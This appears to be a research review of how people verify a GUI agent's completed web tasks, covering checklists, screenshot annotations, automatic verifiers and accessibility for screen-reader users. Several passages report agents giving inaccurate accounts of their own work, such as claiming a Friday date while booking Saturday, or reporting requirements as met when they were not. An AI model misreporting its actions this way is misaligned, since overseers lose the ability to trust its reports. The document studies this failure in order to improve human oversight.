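| Times participants referred to the full trace | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. The checklist looks much better than the flowchart, but its two wrong answers may have been easier to spot. The estimate is also imprecise. If we treat every judgement as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the checklist and the flowchart runs from about −2 to 54 percentage points.

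People also spent over two minutes longer per answer with the checklist, and the extra time may have helped. These times include thinking aloud and writing out reasons, so they are weak evidence of how long a check would take in everyday use. During the study, the researchers realised that "Insufficient information" was a reasonable answer to some questions, and they decided which ones before analysing the results.

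Participants then ranked the three designs and the full Magentic-UI trace, with 1 as the best rank. The full trace came last for preference (a mean rank of 3.00) but first for validation (2.00), because people valued its detail. The checklist came first for preference (2.08) and second for validation (2.25). Only eight participants gave validation rankings. At least one participant ranked each option best and at least one ranked it worst, except that nobody ranked the flowchart best for validation.

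These rankings show what participants thought would help them. Participants never judged answers from the full trace alone in this study, so we don't know whether they were right about the trace.

### Reasonable steps and wrong answers

Six participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process". Another thought it was logical that the agent had visited the right website and its directory of people.

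An agent can follow a sensible plan and still get one step wrong. In a flowchart of the train booking, a box labelled "Choose the date" would look the same whether the agent had clicked Friday or Saturday. This could explain why people did worst with the flowchart, although the different questions could explain it too.

An overview of the process was still useful for finding missing steps. One participant noticed that the agent had never read a review to check whether the reviewer had a child, as the task required. People also struggled when they saw too little of the process. One described the context in the checklist as "very torn apart", and participants went back to the full trace most often when using the checklist.

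Four participants accepted wrong answers because the summary came with supporting evidence. One said the summary had evidence for every criterion they could think of, but that doesn't help if both the agent and the participant missed a criterion. Five participants skipped some of the screenshots when a claim had several.

Annotations also tend to keep a reviewer on the pages that the agent visited. If the agent compares prices at three shops, a reviewer can use marks on the screenshots to confirm that it copied the prices correctly, but not to discover a cheaper fourth shop. One participant complained that citations force people to follow the agent's path. The list of assumptions may partly solve this, because it points to alternatives the agent didn't pursue. Two participants found errors that way.

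Trained reviewers can make the same mistake. A paid annotator working for Rosset and colleagues described giving too much credit to runs that looked mostly correct. In one, the agent opened the right page and collected the names of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps, but never gave the user the list. In another, it selected weekly house cleaning on one platform, then recommended a cleaner it found elsewhere without confirming that this cleaner came weekly.

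### Linking the checklist to text and images

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unclear whether the agent had, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Icons beside each requirement and assumption linked to the supporting images, text or code. Selecting an icon, a highlighted passage or a mark on a screenshot scrolled the other panels to the matching place. The interface also had a short summary with citations and links to the original websites.

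The comparison interface was close to the ordinary Magentic-UI trace, with no annotations or checklist. Neither interface had a live view or a chat.

Twelve new participants used both interfaces, in balanced order, and judged four answers with each. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer, could use a web browser freely, and had to choose between "Yes" and "No". They then rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

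| Measure | Ordinary trace | Checklist and annotations | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Mean time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Mean time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
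| Confidence when people caught an error | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when people accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 37 of 48 with the new interface. Based on the subgroup averages, the new interface improved accuracy only by preventing two false alarms, since participants accepted 22 of the 24 right answers with the ordinary trace and all 24 with the new interface. With either one, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers and missed 11.

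There were too few judgements to rule out a real effect of the interface on the share of errors caught. If we again treat the judgements as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −28 to 28 percentage points.

The clearest benefit of the new interface was speed. When people caught an error, they did so about 41 seconds sooner, but even this difference is uncertain because its interval narrowly includes zero.

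The rise in confidence when people missed an error is more worrying. It is the only effect in the table whose interval excludes zero, and it barely does. It also rests on 11 judgements per interface, some presumably from the same people, and is one of several comparisons. It would be weak evidence on its own, but the HANSEL experiment had similar results. People checked faster and more confidently, but were not significantly more accurate.

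Confidence also became a less useful warning sign. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a right answer were on average 1.4 points more confident than people who accepted a wrong one. With the checklist and annotations, they were 0.1 points less confident, so someone who rechecks only when unsure would have had little reason to recheck the wrong answers.

Participants' comments suggest why they missed errors. Nine participants checked parts with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic, and four checked that the screenshots matched the text. They could do these checks correctly and still miss a mistake elsewhere. One participant accepted the result because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense to them.

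All participants used the annotations, and half said they relied heavily on the requirements. One said an annotation had pointed out something they might have missed. Most ignored the cited summary, and some found the many linked panels hard to learn.

All twelve participants used the text trace, compared with half in the previous study. The links between the text, the checklist and the screenshots may be one reason, and the lack of a live view may be another.

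### Green ticks for false claims

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based their handmade annotations on the agent's own account, even where that account was wrong. If the trace recorded a requirement as met, they marked it with a green tick.

In the train booking, "The ticket is for Friday" would therefore get a green tick, perhaps with a link to a screenshot that shows Saturday. A reviewer could catch the mistake by opening the image and reading the date, but one who only read the ticks would be worse off than with no checklist, because the agent's false claim would look like the result of a check.

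The rule makes the test realistic in one way, since a cheap automatic system could easily base its ticks on the agent's commentary. But it also means we learn little from the experiment about a checklist that someone has compared with the screenshots. Such a checklist would have a red cross beside the date, and people would probably catch many more errors with it.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. One participant said a tick made the system look completely certain. But the study had no version without ticks, so the extra confidence could also have come from the annotations, the links or the greater amount of material.

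*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar problem with explanations outside GUI agents. It compared three aids for checking data that an AI tool had extracted from documents: the full source text, retrieved passages and explanations by a language model. The explanations let people check quickly, but also led them to trust the tool too much and made them less likely to detect its errors. A tick based on the agent's commentary may also be risky, because it gives the reader a model's conclusion instead of the source.

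### What automatic annotation would change

A product can't rely on researchers to annotate each run by hand. Its software would have to choose what to mark, write the requirements and decide which ones the agent met, and it would make mistakes in all three tasks.

HANSEL gives some idea of how well a model can choose what to mark. Zhang and colleagues had two people review all 532 of its highlights. The reviewers considered 446 (83.8%) valid, meaning that the content was visible on the page and relevant to the agent's answer. The figure doesn't show how many important passages HANSEL left unmarked, and a valid highlight can still support a wrong answer.

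Missing annotations can also be informative. In one run, the agent was asked to find the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia and answered from its own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues point out that a user who sees no evidence pages for such an answer has an obvious reason to doubt it.

The verifier by Rosset and colleagues, which gives the screenshots priority over the agent's account, comes close to an automatic checklist. It works roughly as follows:

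1. A model writes the requirements from the user's task alone, before it sees the run. When a model wrote and scored the list in one go, it tended to choose criteria that suited what the agent had done.
2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each requirement, and the program keeps the most relevant ones.
3. A model extracts the evidence from those images and scores the requirements.
4. A separate pass looks for unrequested side effects, which a list written in advance can't anticipate.

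For the train booking, the verifier should find the screenshot with "Sat 12 Dec" and mark the Friday requirement as unmet.

The checklist requirements were hard to write. In one task, the user wanted a live music event in Nashville and songs by the artists performing there. An early version of the checklist also included the ticket price and several links, which the user hadn't asked for, so the run scored 5 of 9 points and failed. The same run scored 5 of 6 points with an improved checklist and passed. A user who sees a red cross beside an invented requirement may waste time on it or start to ignore the crosses.

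The verifier's overall verdicts also contain many false alarms. It passed 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the successes among the 106 runs that outside annotators judged. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks correctly and the same error rates apply. The verifier would reject about 18 of the 20 failures, but also about 25 of the 80 successes. Someone who reviewed only the rejected runs would check about 43 runs and miss about two failures. The extra review may be worthwhile for purchases but not for restaurant suggestions.

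It is also fairly expensive. For a run with 47 screenshots and three requirements, the verifier made 65 calls to language models.

People might defer to an automatic checklist just as they defer to the agent. In a study by Rosset and colleagues, annotators made 59 changes to their outcome or process judgments after reading the verifier's reasoning, and 57 of those changes brought them into agreement with it. Many were probably corrections, since annotators could look at the screenshots again. But the runs had no independent answer key, so we can't tell how often the annotators were right to change their minds.

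### Checks on key page states

Software can check the page at the moments when an agent is likely to fail, instead of annotating a finished run. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for repetitive web tasks such as searching for flights. The tool first runs a task and several variations of it. From the failed runs it writes conditions to check, for example that a text field must contain exactly the value the user specified, and from the successful runs it writes fallback actions.

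During later runs, the tool takes a screenshot before or after the relevant action and uses a model to check whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the agent tries the fallback actions, up to three times. If that fails too, the user gets a message explaining where and why the agent got stuck. Across fifteen task types, agents succeeded 70.1% of the time with these workflows and 24.2% without them.

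The approach could save people a lot of searching. Before building the tool, Liu and colleagues gave six people screen recordings of failed runs and asked what had gone wrong. The participants took about five minutes per run, even though they knew each run had failed.

Nine people then reviewed runs with and without the new workflows. Seven found the tool's messages helpful for understanding what the agent did or where it had trouble, and five found messages based on Magentic-UI's ordinary plan helpful for this. They also gave the agent 9 pieces of advice with the new workflows and 17 without them. Part of that drop must be because the agent failed less often. The study didn't measure how many errors people caught, so it can't show whether ReUseIt makes them better reviewers.

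One participant said that with the conditions "you don't have to watch the agent very carefully". The tool is meant to allow this, but the user then depends on a model's reading of the screenshots. For their benchmark, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether a run had succeeded, based on the final screenshots and the agent's answer. Its verdicts matched a human's on 35 of 45 runs. The page checks used the same model for a narrower task, so they may be more accurate, though not perfect.

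*AgentGUI* shows how a better layout can help people find information in a trace. Its interface separates an agent's reasoning, its tool requests and the responses, and shows how long each part took. Eight participants answered 93% of questions correctly with this interface, compared with 80% with an existing dashboard, and they answered faster. One score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of the gap in accuracy.

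Participants answered factual questions, such as how the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced, and received hints about where to look. They did not have to judge whether the agent's work was correct. A person can quickly find when the agent clicked and still not notice that it clicked the wrong date.

The interface also includes an automatic manager that splits the task into criteria, looks for evidence in the transcript and files, and can tell the agent directly what is missing. In tests with 50 runs per model, a single audit raised the completion rate of one small model from 44% to 78%, and of a larger one from 92% to 98%. A run counted as complete if the required files existed, even if they were full of mistakes.

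### When a passing check hides a defect

The coding experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* shows how people behave when a check passes but the work is wrong. In one billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, yet the supplied tests still passed. Similarly, a green tick can appear beside a requirement the agent has not met.

The instructions told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality, but they still missed most of the silent defects, usually with high confidence. One said they assumed the solution was correct once the tests passed. When the tests failed and a comment described the problem, participants easily recognised the faulty code.

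A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. However, those 11 cases came from only six people, and overall participants did about equally well before and after seeing a visible failure. If the pattern holds for GUI agents, an occasional red cross would do little to keep people alert through a series of green ticks.

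Feedback on their own mistakes may have helped participants more. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, then completed three more. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, although practice could account for some of the improvement. In each round, about 91% of attempts included extra checks. But participants recognised the defect in 54% of attempts in the second round, up from 31% in the first, apparently because they chose better checks and interpreted the results more accurately.

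This suggests that a specific checklist would be more useful than a general reminder to be careful. In the billing task, a test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the bug, because the balance should come to zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have. For the train booking, a similarly specific instruction would be "Compare the date on the ticket with the date you asked for." *Looks Fine to Me* did not test checklists, so this is a guess.

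Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. The average thoroughness rating was 4.14 out of 5 when they caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people caught one defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing a person's checks with their usual standard, because some people give higher ratings than others for the same amount of work. An interface might therefore do better to ask users what they checked, rather than how sure they are, before they accept a result.

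## What does it cost to move between text and images?

Comparing a text log with screenshots takes time and memory, but nobody seems to have measured how much of either it takes when people review a GUI agent's work. The nearest evidence comes from older experiments on learning from text and diagrams and from a few recent studies in which people supervised an agent while it worked.

In the train booking, a reviewer reads "I'll choose Friday 11 December" in the log, keeps the date in mind, searches the screenshot for the date field and compares the two. They then return to the log, find where they stopped and read the next claim. The reviewer can look in the right place and still miss an error. If they remember only that the agent was choosing a date, a form with Saturday filled in will look correct.

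### What experiments on learning found

Psychologists call the basic problem split attention. When a text and a diagram make sense only together, people have to combine them in working memory, which holds very little at once. Kalyuga, who studies instructional design, attributes the difficulty to searching and switching between the two. People learn less from separated text and pictures than from the same material integrated, a finding called the split-attention effect. The spatial contiguity effect is much the same finding expressed as a design rule: words help more when they are close to the part of the picture they describe.

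Paul Chandler and John Sweller published some of the original experiments in 1991. In one, industrial trainees used electrical instructions that they could understand only by combining the text with the diagram. Over three months, trainees did better when the text was on the diagram. The advantage disappeared when people could understand each part of the material on its own.

Chandler and Sweller also found a redundancy effect. When a diagram was clear by itself, adding commentary made learning worse, even if the commentary was printed on the diagram. Learners apparently spent effort matching the words to a picture they already understood.

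A 2006 meta-analysis by Paul Ginns found that integrating text and pictures had a large effect for complex material (Cohen's d = 0.78, measured in standard deviations) and a small, statistically insignificant one for simple material (d = 0.28). This fits the theory described by Jang, Schunn and Nokes (2011), in which split attention does most harm when the material already takes up most of a person's working memory. A second meta-analysis, Cenkci and Schroeder's *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments* (2018), also supported the effect. The cause of the effect is still unclear, according to Schroeder and Cenkci's *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle* (2020).

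All of these studies measured learning by testing what participants understood or remembered after studying correct material. A reviewer, however, is checking text that may be false and doesn't need to remember it the next day. An effect of 0.78 on a test score therefore can't be converted into a number of missed errors.

### Distance and memory

The task in *Distance Matters* (Bauhoff, Huff and Schwan, 2012) is closer to checking. Participants compared two pictures of a mechanical pendulum clock and had to find any differences, of which there could be none, one or two. When the pictures were further apart, people looked back and forth less often, which suggests that they tried to remember more from each look.

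Eye movements are a tricky measure of effort. A reviewer may look back and forth between the log and the screenshots less often because comparing them has become easier, or because each move is harder and the reviewer is relying more on memory.

*The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect* (2019) reports three experiments that varied the distance between pieces of information. Placing two pictures farther apart left people with less visual memory for a second task but didn't slow them down. Placing a picture and written text farther apart slowed people down but didn't affect the second task. In the last experiment, with realistic learning materials, people looked back and forth between text and pictures less when the two were separate, though increasing the distance further made no additional difference. People learned equally well in every layout.

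Moving two panels a few centimetres closer together may therefore not help reviewers much. The pictures in the first experiment are like two screenshots, and the text and picture in the second are like a log entry and its screenshot. Distance might therefore burden reviewers' memory when they compare two screenshots, and slow them down when they compare a log entry with its screenshot.

### Counting the moves

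A reviewer who checks one claim at each of 12 steps reads a log entry, looks at its screenshot, and returns to the log for the next entry. By the last screenshot, they have made 24 looks and moved between panels 23 times. Checking only three steps takes five moves.

Checking k claims one at a time takes 2k − 1 moves between the log and the screenshots. Someone who remembers b claims on each trip needs 2⌈k/b⌉ − 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. They return to the log less often but still have to page through the screenshots.

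| Claims remembered per trip | Moves for 12 claims | Moves for 3 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 5 |
| 2 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 |

A reviewer could read the whole log first and then look at all the screenshots. This requires only one switch from text to images, but the reviewer would have to remember 12 claims and would probably forget details such as whether a date was a Friday or a Saturday.

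Many steps also contain more than one claim. If each log entry gives a date, a destination and a number of passengers, and the reviewer checks these one at a time, checking 12 steps takes 71 moves between text and image, and checking three steps takes 17.

Three relevant steps out of twelve is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the steps in their web runs mattered for the answer. But the reviewer can avoid moving between text and images for the other nine only if they know which three to check.

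These counts are hard to convert into time. If each move took two seconds, which is only a guess, 23 moves would take 46 seconds and five would take 10. In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people spent almost four minutes on each answer with the ordinary trace, so moving between panels would take up a noticeable part of that time but not most of it. Having to remember details between panels could matter more, because forgetting one can make the whole comparison useless.

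### Supervising an agent with two panels

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how people divide their attention between an agent's text and its actions. Dark patterns are designs that push users into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box consenting to data sharing. The researchers built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video websites, each with one dark pattern.

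Twenty-two people did eight of the tasks by themselves and oversaw OpenAI's Operator, a web agent, on the other eight, so each task had about eleven people in each condition. When overseeing, participants watched a recording with the agent's plan in one panel and its actions on the screen in the other. They could pause the recording, let it continue if they approved, or skip the rest if they disagreed. The researchers judged whether participants had avoided the dark pattern, and participants filled out a questionnaire and were interviewed.

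The rates Tang and colleagues list show that people avoided the dark pattern more often with oversight in ten of the 16 tasks and less often in two. In the other four, everyone avoided it in both conditions. Tang and colleagues write, however, that oversight helped in 14 tasks. Averaged over all the tasks, avoidance rose from 72% to 85%.

Operator itself probably deserves some of the credit. In an earlier test without an overseer, it had avoided the dark pattern in eleven tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Grouping the tasks this way gives the following averages:

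| Tasks | People working alone | People overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that Operator handled safely by itself | 90% | 98% |
| 5 in which Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

People did much worse when the decision was left to them, but still better than when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues think this is because participants were cautious and often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Ending the task can protect a user who never notices the dark pattern.

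The two panels seem to have made supervision harder. Most participants shifted their attention between them, although some relied only on the written plan. The eight who described switching back and forth often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent did something. One assumed the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest.

Participants also tended to look only where the agent was working. Four attended only to the product the agent selected and overlooked manipulative claims about the others. In the questionnaire, participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent and 59% when working alone.

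It's difficult to say how much of this the split screen caused, because Tang and colleagues didn't compare it with a single-panel version and inferred the mental strain from interviews. People who watch a recording also can't scroll to another part of the page, so they would probably have focused on the agent's path in any layout. They may have noticed fewer dark patterns partly because Operator had already avoided some of them.

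Screenshots of a finished run stay still while the reviewer reads, so the reviewer is less likely than someone watching live to miss an action because they were looking at the wrong panel. They still have to connect the text to the image.

### Seeing a problem and stopping it

Making an agent's actions easier to see may not be enough. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people use four oversight strategies on live websites. The strategies differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they were involved while the agent did it.

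The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. The agent took fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies, but people with a plan were not correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it was visible.

Interviews suggested that people decided whether to step in based partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgement, not only on which controls they had. For example, if an agent is about to pay for a ticket for the wrong day, the text and the screenshot might both show Saturday, but a reviewer could still treat the payment page as a routine step.

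Chen and colleagues compared ways of organising supervision, not text with images. Their results suggest that a better layout might help people see an error but not make them more likely to act on it. For a person reviewing a finished purchase, preventing the error would have been more useful than finding it, but that depends on decisions made before the trace existed.

### What researchers have measured so far

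No published study appears to count how often people switch between text and images when they review a GUI agent, or to estimate how much time or effort each switch takes. Several studies measure something similar.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with 48 people, participants confirmed a result by comparing its screenshot with the agent's list of actions. On average, they spent 32 seconds per task confirming results and another 22 seconds locating errors. These times include reading, comparing and deciding, so they don't show how long participants spent moving between the list and the image.

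In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly counted switches between a person's own work and the agent's, rather than between text and images. Their 30 participants solved arithmetic problems while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. With an ordinary chat interface, participants turned to the agent about 13 times in an eight-minute session and stayed about 13 seconds each time. Each visit counted as one switch, even if the participant looked back and forth between the chat and the spreadsheet several times.

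*Looks Fine to Me* recorded where people looked while overseeing a coding agent, so it provides little evidence about comparing a log with screenshots of an interface.

A direct measurement would need eye tracking and at least two layouts with the same text and images. It would also need planted contradictions, such as Friday in the log and Saturday in the screenshot beside it. Without these, a layout would look like an improvement even if people switched less because they had stopped checking.

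### Putting the text on the image

The obvious remedy for split attention is to put the text next to what it describes. Tang and colleagues recommend highlights and short status messages on the page itself, but they haven't tested them. Sidekick does something similar and also replaces some of the reading with speech.

Sidekick works with an existing agent, reading its messages aloud and marking each object on the screen when the voice mentions it. In one example, the agent says that a cat in a photo is selected and that it will click a button. A box appears around the cat for less than a second as the voice says "cat". Sidekick then marks the click location and the button in the same way. When users return after working on something else, Sidekick can use the same combination of speech, screenshots and marks to replay what the agent did.

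Some research on learning supports using speech, because people can listen to an explanation while they look at a picture. Kalyuga cites an experiment in which students learned more from a geometry diagram with spoken statements than from one with written statements. But speech is hard to skim, and a person who misses a date has to replay the recording.

The Sidekick experiment compared three ways of following the agent: an ordinary chat, a chat with a small window of text summaries, and the full version of Sidekick. The full version had a similar window with colours and a small screenshot, as well as the speech, marks and replay. The experiment had the agent make two mistakes in each spreadsheet column, and participants lost points for any that remained.

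| Measure per session | Chat | Chat and text window | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left in the spreadsheet | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Switches to the agent | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds per visit | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Overall workload, from 0 to 100 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 54.1 |

People left about half as many errors with Sidekick as with the chat, a statistically significant difference. Switches, time and workload did not differ significantly. A second text display had little effect by itself, and one participant couldn't read it while working on the arithmetic.

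This is the best evidence so far that combining images with other feedback helps people correct a GUI agent's mistakes. It doesn't show that placing text on the image helped, because Sidekick also compared the screen before and after each action, changed colour when the agent seemed to be struggling, and paused the agent after more than eight consecutive errors. Twenty-one participants said the colours helped them know when to step in, and a person could benefit from that warning without comparing text with an image.

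These results also have limited bearing on reviewing a finished run, because participants were mostly young adults recruited through a university and could correct the spreadsheet while the agent was working. Some found Sidekick distracting. One preferred the chat because the full display had "too many things going on", and wanted only a simple colour signal.

### Linking steps to their screenshots

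A link from a log entry to its screenshot saves the reviewer from searching through a dozen similar images, but it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. A reviewer who checks 12 claims through links still moves between the text and an image 23 times, and has to find the relevant field, such as a date, in each image.

This may be why the linked interface in the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more. Zhou and colleagues gave everyone in their larger experiment such links because people in the first study had found them useful. That experiment had no version without links, so we can't tell how much time the links saved.

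*AgentGUI* provides some evidence that layout matters even when people have access to the same kinds of information. Its eight participants saved the most time, 74 seconds per question, on questions about the files an agent had produced. They reported less mental demand, effort and frustration than with the older dashboard. But they mainly looked things up in text rather than checking the text against screenshots.

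A link could also highlight the exact place in the image, so the reviewer wouldn't have to search for it. But the reviewer might then look only at the highlighted part. If the departure time is highlighted, they may confirm that the train leaves at 7:45 and overlook the date just above it.

### Checking fewer steps at once

Reducing the number of steps is the most direct way to cut switching between text and images, since every omitted comparison saves two moves. Dividing the same run into smaller parts can also help. When Zhou and colleagues let people confirm an agent's work at several points instead of only at the end, the average time per confirmation fell by 38%. Participants only had to compare the latest steps with the current screen, rather than think about the whole history.

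Confirmations took more time overall because there were more of them, but locating errors sooner and having the agent repeat less work saved time. Total time fell by about 29% when the error came early and by only about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task about 4.5% longer.

A reviewer who receives a finished run can't save the agent any work, but could still check the run in parts. For a train booking, the interface could group the steps into search, choice of train and payment, and show one result screen for each. The reviewer would then make three comparisons instead of twelve. No experiment has tested this, and the reviewer would miss an error that was visible only in a hidden step.

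People who use a screen reader or magnifier may gain even more from having fewer places to compare, because they often can't see two panels at once.

### When a second record is worth the cost

Repetition between text and screenshots is useful to a reviewer if the two records could disagree, even though the redundancy effect suggests leaving out material that repeats what a person already knows. For example, the agent writes "I'll choose Friday", but software captures the screenshot of the date field. Comparing the two can expose a misclick, such as the wrong date in the travel booking that Zhou and colleagues observed.

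Comparing the agent's commentary with its final summary is usually less informative, since the same model wrote both. A caption that a model generates from a screenshot is also a poor check on that screenshot. It might help the reviewer find the date, but its agreement with the image only shows that the model read the image correctly. Similarly, if the coordinates in the action log are used to mark a click on a screenshot, the mark will always match the log.

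A rough calculation can help decide whether a comparison is worthwhile. Let c be the time it takes, L the time the user would lose if they missed the error, and p the chance that the comparison reveals an error they would otherwise miss. The comparison saves time on average if:

p × L > c

Suppose it takes 15 seconds to compare the date in the log with the screenshot, and half an hour to change a wrong ticket. The comparison is worth making if it has more than a 1 in 120 chance of exposing an error. The threshold would be lower if the ticket were non-refundable. The reviewer has little reason to compare the log and screenshot for a step in which the agent only scrolled down, unless something important might have been further down the page.

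## How do blind and low-vision people check what an agent did?

Blind people check what an agent did mainly by listening to the agent's text and then going through the application with a screen reader. For anything visual, they often ask another AI system or a sighted person. The two main studies of blind people using GUI agents didn't measure how many errors participants caught. The nearest figure comes from a study of AI tools for spreadsheets, in which twelve blind people missed about half of the visual errors.

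### Listening to a log

A screen reader presents the text and controls on a page one after another. If the developer makes each step of a text log a list item, the user can press a key to hear the next step. For the misclick in the invented train booking, a good entry would be "Step 5 of 12. Clicked button, Saturday 12 December." An entry with only coordinates would be useless to someone who can't see the screenshot.

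A screenshot stores words as pixels, so unless someone attaches text to it, a screen reader can usually announce only "graphic" or a file name. Some screen readers can recognise text in an image, but the user has to ask for this each time. Circling a wrong date on the screenshot doesn't help a user who can't see the circle. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes the same problem with AI systems that explain their answers with heatmaps, which are coloured overlays on an image.

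A sighted reviewer can scan a log for the dates, but a screen-reader user has to hear every entry or find a way to jump to the right one. Patapati (2026) points out in *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* that screen-reader users rely on headings and search for this, and that both work much less well when a page has no clear structure. Search also works best for words the user already has in mind. If an agent wrote that it was choosing Friday but clicked Saturday, a user who searched the log for "Friday" would find the agent's sentence but not the click.

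A 12-step log has about 1,000 words if each step takes 500 characters, as in the earlier storage estimate. Listening to all of it takes five minutes at 200 words a minute, or two and a half at 400, a speed some experienced users can follow. On a 40-character braille display, each step takes 13 lines.

In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind people described how they checked instructions that AI tools had given them for technical problems. They carried out each step, listened to the screen reader's response and often retraced their steps to make sure they hadn't changed anything else. Tasks that take a sighted person seconds could take them minutes. Four participants also complained that the tools gave long answers even when asked for short ones.

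### How screen-reader users confirm their own actions

The best measurements of this difference come from people doing tasks themselves. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 everyday Windows tasks, such as adding a frying pan to an online cart or making a chart in Excel.

| Average per task | Sighted | Blind or low-vision |
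|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99% | 85% |
| Time | 92 seconds | 211 seconds |
| Mouse actions | 52 | 0 |
| Keyboard actions | 21 | 179 |

The blind and low-vision participants pressed keys about as fast as the sighted ones clicked and typed, but they took longer because they needed many more actions. About 72% of their key presses were arrow keys or Tab, which they used to move around. They also paused to let the screen reader finish speaking.

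Blind and low-vision participants waited for the spoken feedback and then repeated the action to confirm its result, a habit the researchers call "verify-before-commit". Sighted participants rarely repeated anything because they could see what had happened. Repeating actions was slower, but it led to fewer premature or incorrect ones. Someone reviewing a finished run can safely select a date again to check it, but can't use this method on every step, because pressing "Pay" again may do harm.

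Moving between programs was especially disruptive because it often reset the screen reader's position, and participants had to work out where they were before continuing. In tasks that mostly spanned several programs, they succeeded 66% of the time and took almost five minutes on average. A screen-reader user who compares a log in one window with a booking in another faces the same problem. Checking twelve claims one at a time takes 23 moves between windows, and the user may lose their place on any of them.

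These timings probably differ from what people would achieve on their own computers. All the blind and low-vision participants controlled the researchers' laptops remotely, while five of the eight sighted participants were in the room. The researchers had checked that the delay was small, but two participants' personal keyboard shortcuts didn't work.

The dataset also suggests why screen-reader users may find it hard to use an agent's log as directions. Zhang and colleagues observed that many sighted people check an answer by repeating the agent's steps on the website. A screen-reader user can't repeat a click at a pair of coordinates and has to find a way to reach the same control with the keyboard.

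An agent that used only the keyboard might leave a more useful log, but in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 41.7% of the tasks with the keyboard alone, compared with 78.3% with a mouse and keyboard. Even when limited to the keyboard, it often typed long commands where the participants would have moved through folders and menus, and it sometimes stopped before pressing "Save" or "Submit". Newer models may do better, but they won't necessarily choose the route that their users would find easiest to follow.

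### Magnifying a screenshot

Many people with low vision read a screen by enlarging it, changing its colours or using a screen reader for part of the work. They may be able to see a wrong date in a screenshot, but only if they can find it and the text is clear enough to read.

A magnifier that enlarges a full-screen image m times in each direction shows 1/m² of it at once. At 150%, the user sees 44% of the image. At 400%, they see one sixteenth, so looking at every part of the 13 screenshots from a 12-step run would take at least 208 views. Most people would look only at the relevant parts, but they need to know where those are. An annotation helps if it is in view, but otherwise the user has to search for it.

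Magnification also makes it harder to see a log entry and its screenshot together. They may fit side by side on a normal display, while a magnifier shows only one of them. A link that opens the screenshot at the marked place would save some searching, but an error just beside the mark may be outside the enlarged area.

Enlarging a saved screenshot enlarges its pixels, so small letters blur. The user can't change the font, and reversing the colours affects the whole picture. A thin ring or pale highlight on the screenshot may be hard to see even when it is in view. Text in a log can stay sharp at any size and wrap to fit the window.

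There is very little evidence on how people with low vision review what an agent did. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues excluded the one participant who used both a magnifier and a screen reader from their analysis of how people worked. They also tested an agent with its view magnified to 150%, and its success rate fell to 28.3%. Controls were often just outside its view, and it couldn't work out which way to move to find them. This result is weak evidence about how people who have used a magnifier for years would do.

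### Three weeks with OLLA

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these studies with a GUI agent. The researchers built OLLA, an agent for Windows that works with screen readers, and eight blind people used it on their own computers for three weeks. Participants gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs, including Word, Excel and Zoom.

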